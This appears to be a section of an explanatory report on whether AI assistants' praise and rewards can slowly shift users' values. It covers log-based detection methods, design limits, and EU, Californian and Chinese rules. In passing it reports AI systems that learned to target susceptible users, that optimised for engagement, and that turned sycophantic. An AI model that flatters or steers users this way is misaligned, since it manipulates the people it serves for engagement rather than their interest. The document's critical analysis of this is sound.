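Trials are slow, but companies already hold records of what their users do. In *Attractor Inversion*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, George, Iyer and colleagues propose a way to find signs of steering in such records. They used two laboratory tasks of the kind in which Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had placed the rewards. In one, people chose between two buttons, and in the other, they had to respond to one signal but not another.

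The researchers modeled the choices with a very small recurrent network, a program that reads a person's choices and rewards in order and updates a running summary after each one. The summary is only four numbers, so they could examine how it behaves. They asked where the model's leaning would settle if the same event kept happening, such as pressing one button and getting nothing. They call this end state a fixed point.

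For unrewarded presses of one button, the fixed point in ordinary play was a log-odds of −0.24, or a 44% chance of making a particular choice. When an adversary had placed the rewards, it was +1.11, or 75%. The fixed points for rewarded presses didn't shift significantly. In this game, then, steering showed up in what people did after an unrewarded press. An auditor of Ruth's assistant might likewise learn most from the evenings when it didn't praise her.

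In the second task, the fixed point for holding back changed sign, from −2.81 to +1.32, and the one for responding split into several unstable points. People's fixed points in ordinary play also predicted their susceptibility to the adversary, with a correlation of −0.60. George and colleagues propose fitting such a network to each user's log and flagging anyone whose fixed point drifts further than it naturally would.

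They describe the method as deployable, but a live assistant differs greatly from these tasks. In the tasks, each button press selects one of two options and is either rewarded or not. In a conversation, someone has to decide what counts as a choice and what counts as a reward before fitting a model. Earlier work with these networks also mostly used simple tasks, such as choosing between two options, as Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024) note in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*.

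The laboratory researchers also knew which players had faced an adversary. For a live product, they would need to know how far people drift when nobody is steering them, since a new job or a new baby can change how someone spends their evenings more than an assistant's compliments would. Even with a good estimate of normal drift, a test that flagged the most extreme 1% of ordinary users would produce 100,000 false alarms at a service with ten million of them. A company could still use the method to decide which features to test in a proper trial. But because the method predicts who is easy to steer, a company could also use it to choose whom to steer.

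And because a log records only behaviour, even a correct alarm wouldn't show that anyone's values had changed.

### Who could run the tests?

Outside researchers can audit an assistant's praise with ordinary test accounts and build their own assistant for a trial of a few weeks. They can't switch off praise for 40,000 users of a commercial product, but its owner could do so quite easily. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-term Measurements* that private companies own most of the long-term records of how people use chatbots. These companies are therefore best able to detect a slow shift in users' values, though they also have the most to lose by finding one.

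Researchers and AI companies can cooperate on such studies. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports a month-long experiment, run with OpenAI, that randomly assigned people to talk to an AI about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. It tested whether daily use changed people's later preferences. The researchers' earlier experiments had asked people straight after a single chat whether they would rather share their feelings with an AI or a person next time, so the answers might have reflected only that chat. A month is better, but by the arithmetic above it is still short for a change in values.

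Users can also donate their chats to researchers, who then don't have to rely on the company. But donors are volunteers, so they may not be typical, and people who know that someone will read their chats may write differently. Values are also hard to infer from text. Mitchell and colleagues warn that programs that estimate psychological traits from people's writing give only weak approximations, and that a person's failure to mention something doesn't show that it's absent. Ruth's log would contain little about her friends even if she saw them every night, because her assistant never asks about them.

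Any log detailed enough to reveal a change in Ruth's priorities would also reveal much else about her, and about friends who never agreed to be studied. Even with names removed, someone could recognise her from the remaining details. Mitchell and colleagues suggest techniques that analyse data without collecting it all in one place, or that add random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. The noise hides individuals but leaves averages roughly intact, so it works much better for comparing large groups than for flagging individual users.

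Consent is also difficult, because people who know that a study is about praise and values may discount the praise. Rahman and colleagues told participants that their study was about giving advice, then explained its real purpose at the end and let them withdraw their data. This approach is easier to defend for a half-hour session than for a year-long study. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for consent repeatedly during a long study. Researchers could tell people at the start that some features of the assistant will vary and that the surveys cover many parts of their lives, without saying which feature they are testing.

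## What limits on the design of assistants follow, and which are already in force?

A company can change how its assistant gives praise without waiting for a year-long trial, because existing experiments already support some designs over others. Every limit has drawbacks, though, including for users who like encouragement. The experiments measured interest, effort and behaviour. Nobody has tested whether any of these limits protects a person's values, so even for the best-supported limit, that is a guess.

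### Praise that informs

Ruth's assistant writes: "Great job, Ruth! Eight tasks today, exactly what I was hoping for. Let's make it nine tomorrow." This is controlling praise, because it holds her to the assistant's standard and presses her to do more. An informational version might be: "Your summary puts the termination clause first, so the client can find it without reading the whole contract." This tells Ruth what worked and why, and is equally useful whether or not she works the next day.

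The evidence for preferring informational praise is only moderate, because few experiments have compared it with controlling praise.

Informational praise is also harder to give, because the assistant has to judge the summary correctly. If the clause is in the wrong place, a detailed compliment does more damage than "Great job". Some users would also miss the cheering. Tomas asked for it, and a beginner close to giving up may need it more than an analysis of their technique.

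This limit could even backfire for Ruth's priorities. Informational praise tends to make people keener on what they are praised for, so an assistant that gave it only for work might draw her further from her friends than one that nagged her. Praising her dinners as well might not help, because Etkin's experiments suggest that keeping count can make a pleasure feel like work. It would be safer for the assistant to comment on how well she did something, but not on how she divides her evenings unless she asks.

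### No rewards for time alone

Tangible rewards given just for working on an interesting task reduced people's later interest in it. Deci and colleagues found this in enough experiments that the evidence is fairly good, though it is weaker for points that buy nothing. Rewards for time spent talking to the assistant are even harder to defend, because the company gains from the extra use whether or not the user does.

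A complete ban on rewarding time spent would deprive beginners of useful encouragement. A new violinist may want a point for 20 minutes of practice because playing isn't fun yet, and the stickers in the vegetable trial didn't harm the children. An assistant could reasonably reward time when the user asks it to, the task is dull or unfamiliar, and the time is spent away from the app.

### Lotteries, surprises and streaks

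Experiments only partly support the comparison critics often make between unpredictable rewards and slot machines. Animals usually keep responding for longer after irregular rewards stop than after regular ones do. But in Bouton's experiments predictable pellets, not unpredictable ones, produced a habit. RaCaS steered people with regular rewards, and the surprise certificate in the nursery school did no harm.

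The case for banning unpredictable rewards from assistants is weak, and a ban could easily prohibit the wrong ones. It would cover an occasional remark about a good piece of work but not Ruth's nightly praise, which is predictable. A better rule would require rewards to depend on what the person did and never on chance. This would still rule out some useful schemes, such as the prize draws that some clinics use in addiction treatment.

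GitHub's streak counters and Silverman and Barasch's experiments on broken streaks provide better evidence against rewards that people can lose. The drawback of banning them is clearest in the trial with American veterans, where a walking game worked when participants stood to lose money but made no significant difference otherwise. For people who don't choose to risk a loss, an app can count total days instead of consecutive ones, so someone who has meditated on 140 days keeps that total after missing one.

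### Goals the user sets, and rewards that fade

In the Indian walking trial, people who chose their own step target walked more than those with a fixed one, which is good evidence that choice makes a reward more effective while the reward lasts. Evidence about interest after the reward ends is mixed. In Greene and colleagues' classrooms, the pupils who picked which activities would earn them credit lost more interest than anyone else.

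Nguyen gives the stronger reason for letting users set their goals. A person finds out whether a goal suits them by living with it, so they need to be able to change it. The assistant could ask every few months whether the goal still makes sense, without showing the current score. Timing matters, because Ridge's drinker shouldn't reconsider her rule while someone is offering her wine. But people sometimes choose badly. Dieters can set a calorie target that is too low for any adult, so an app still needs some limits of its own.

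The token-economy literature supports fading out rewards, though few studies compared ways of doing it. If an assistant commented once a day in the first month and then halved the number every month, Ruth would get about 60 remarks in a year instead of 365. She would also find out whether she still wanted to work late without the remarks.

Therapists fade tokens, or gradually withdraw them, to make a change last. Tomas wants that for his exercise, but Ruth never chose to put work first, so fading could make an unwanted change more durable for her. Assistants should therefore fade rewards only for goals the user has chosen. Fading also makes rewards irregular, so the assistant should explain the plan in advance. Some people would still be worse off, since many of the gains in the exercise trials shrank once the rewards ended, and a lonely user may want the encouragement to continue.

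### A record of praise, and an off switch

Suppose Ruth could open a page showing that, over the past 90 days, her assistant had praised her 214 times for finishing tasks and never for spending time with friends. She might not care, or it might prompt her to call someone.

The support for such a record is indirect. People in the button game would probably have chosen differently if they had seen the full list of rewards, but nobody showed it to them. John and Shelley could see everything their Fitbits counted. She might also treat the record as another score to raise, or become more conscious that she was working for praise. So she should be able to look it up, but the assistant shouldn't show her a total every evening. Auditors could use the same record if it included the timing of each reward.

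An off switch for praise is easy to add and gives users a small version of the GitHub experiment. Ruth could turn the praise off for a few weeks and see how she spent her evenings. But people who enjoy praise have no reason to use the switch. Making "off" the default would reach them, though it would also take encouragement away from people who would never think to ask for it.

### No use of engagement data to choose what to praise

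The best evidence of how the problem could arise supports this limit, though neither of the two studies measured anyone's values. Williams and colleagues' model learned to single out susceptible simulated users, and Meta's assistant learned new habits from real users' heart reactions.

Dropping the data altogether would prevent useful tailoring. Adams and colleagues' step goals adapted to each person's recent walking, and Aguilera and colleagues' program learned which messages were followed by more walking for each person. Both adjusted to walking, the outcome they were meant to improve. An assistant could likewise learn which messages get Tomas out of the door without learning which ones bring him back to the app.

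Ratings are harder to classify. A thumbs-down may be the only way a company learns that its praise is irritating. The company could use ratings to change the tone of praise for everyone without using them to decide which activities or users to praise, but outsiders would struggle to check that it had done so. A cap on total influence, such as Kanwal and Tran's, could serve as a backstop once someone has chosen a baseline.

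### What EU law already bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned companies from offering AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A regulator would also have to show that the system distorted someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing" their ability to make an informed decision, and that the person would otherwise have decided differently.

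Parts of the Act suit slow influence quite well. Its preamble includes harms that accumulate over time, and the company need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour if that was the effect. But the harm must still be significant, and the preamble's main examples are serious effects on health or finances. Two extra evenings of work a week would hardly qualify, especially if they led to a promotion.

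The EU has stopped one rewards programme without proving that it harmed anyone. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users of the app earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange them for vouchers. Within weeks, the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of such features before launch. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of addiction, particularly among children.

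That August, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to replace it with another that would get round the withdrawal. The case ended without a ruling that TikTok had broken the law, so it didn't settle how addictive a reward has to be to break it. The duty to assess risks applies only to services that the Commission has designated as very large platforms or search engines, so an assistant would have to be part of one for the duty to cover it.

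### The proposed off switch

In November 2026, the Commission proposed a much wider law, the Digital Fairness Act. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to agree on it. Companies would then have 12 months to comply, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the Commission could fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces in ways "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. It does not require significant harm.

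*Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that services would also have to let users disable features that encourage compulsive use. The duty would cover features designed for that purpose and those whose effect the company could reasonably have foreseen. Including foreseeable effects matters for assistants, which can learn to steer people without anyone intending it. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and another recent one, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

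ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that the Commission has no clinical evidence that such features cause addiction. It adds that "compulsive" or "excessive" use could also describe reading an absorbing book. The complaint about vagueness is fair, since a streak of daily Spanish lessons might look like compulsion to one person and diligence to another. But a legislator can give people a way to turn off a feature they dislike without first showing that the feature makes them ill.

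*The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), by an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, makes the opposite criticism, that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Ruth, for example, likes her evening praise and would leave it on.

The proposal is also limited for someone in Ruth's position because the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) confines the new rules to commercial practices between businesses and consumers. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out that continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision". So if praise kept her subscribed, a regulator might have a case. But her loss was the dinners she skipped to finish reports, and skipping dinner isn't a transaction with the company.

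The Commission does count lost time as a harm to consumers. Its impact assessment, which Domínguez de Olazábal cites, estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm a year, including the value of that time. But Ruth spends only a few minutes a day with her assistant, and she lost her evenings to work for her employer.

### The clause California dropped

California came close to regulating reward schedules directly. In 2025, a State Assembly committee examined a version of SB 243, a bill on companion chatbots, that would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". A child psychiatry association supported the bill, and technology trade groups opposed it.

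The enacted law, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), omits the clause and has no other provision on rewards. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol on suicide and self-harm. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, other amendments weakened the bill, such as replacing outside audits with self-reporting, and lost it some support.

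The wording about unpredictable intervals would not have covered Ruth's nightly praise anyway, and it might have covered an honest but unexpected compliment. The wording about engagement was closer to the problem, but broad enough to worry anyone whose assistant was simply getting more useful.

The enacted law may not cover Ruth's assistant, because it excludes bots used only for certain purposes, including "productivity and analysis related to source information". An assistant that also chats with her about her day might not qualify for this exemption. Even if the law applies, only someone who has suffered "injury in fact" can sue under it, so Ruth would have to persuade a court that a year of compliments had injured her.

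### China's rule on pleasing users too much

China's rules on human-like AI services come closest to describing what happened to Ruth, because they count lost friendships as a harm in their own right. The rules took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. In the translation in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they forbid "excessively catering to users" in a way that makes users emotionally dependent or addicted and damages their real-life relationships.

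The wording seems to require all of these elements, so a regulator would need to show dependency as well as damaged friendships. A separate article bars providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. This ban may not cover an effect that training produced by accident.

Several of the practical duties resemble the design limits. Providers must let people leave easily and may not keep them talking once they ask to stop. They need separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from chats. They must also remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, a reminder Ruth would never see.

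Her assistant might also fall outside the rules because they apply to services that provide ongoing emotional interaction and exclude work assistants that don't. A planner that reviews tasks looks like a work assistant, but one that comforts and encourages its user every night could be offering emotional support. Latham & Watkins also thinks the rules are unlikely to extend to providers outside China.

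Fines are at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life and health and causes harm. These amounts would be negligible for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to suspend new registrations or shut the service down, which would be much more serious.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents describing how they want their models to behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI writes that the assistant exists to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time". An October 2025 revision added a section on real-world ties, which discourages language that could leave people isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant.

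Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to avoid sycophancy and to avoid fostering "excessive engagement or reliance" that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, as when someone wants working code and doesn't want to learn to write it.

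These standards are stricter than any of the laws, since a model can fall short of them without injuring anyone. But Leila's case showed a weakness in the test of reflection. The documents also mostly cover what a model writes in a conversation. Each of Ruth's compliments could meet the standards on its own, and a product team could add streaks to the app without changing the model's behaviour.

Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that a model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy in February 2025, about two months before the company released a sycophantic update that it had to withdraw. Outsiders can use published rules to criticise a company, but users can't easily enforce them.

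### Which rules would reach a slow and pleasant shift?

Suppose a trial has shown that Ruth's assistant moved her priorities a little further towards work each week. She enjoys the praise, her health is fine, she earns more than before, and she has no complaints.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main obstacle | Would it reach her case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban on manipulation | In force | Significant harm | Very unlikely |
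| EU Digital Services Act, risk assessment | In force | The service must be a designated one | Possibly |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Her use isn't compulsive, and the dinners aren't transactions | Perhaps as regards her subscription |
| California's SB 243 | In force | No rule on rewards | No |
| China's rules on human-like services | In force | Emotional service, dependency and damaged relationships | Possibly, if it counts as an emotional service |
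| OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents | Published | No outside enforcement | In spirit |

Ruth's contentment is an obstacle to a law that relies on the injured person to sue. Such a law works only if she thinks she has lost something, and Ruth no longer minds about the dinners as she once would have. Her friends may mind a good deal, but they have no contract with the company and can't see what the assistant wrote.

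A regulator who examines an assistant's design can act without a complaint from the user. The Commission acted against TikTok Lite because of how the programme worked and what TikTok had failed to assess, without anyone having to prove an injury. A similar assessment of an assistant would need to record which activities the assistant praises and compare the priorities of users who receive praise with those of users who don't. None of the rules in the table expressly requires a company to do either.
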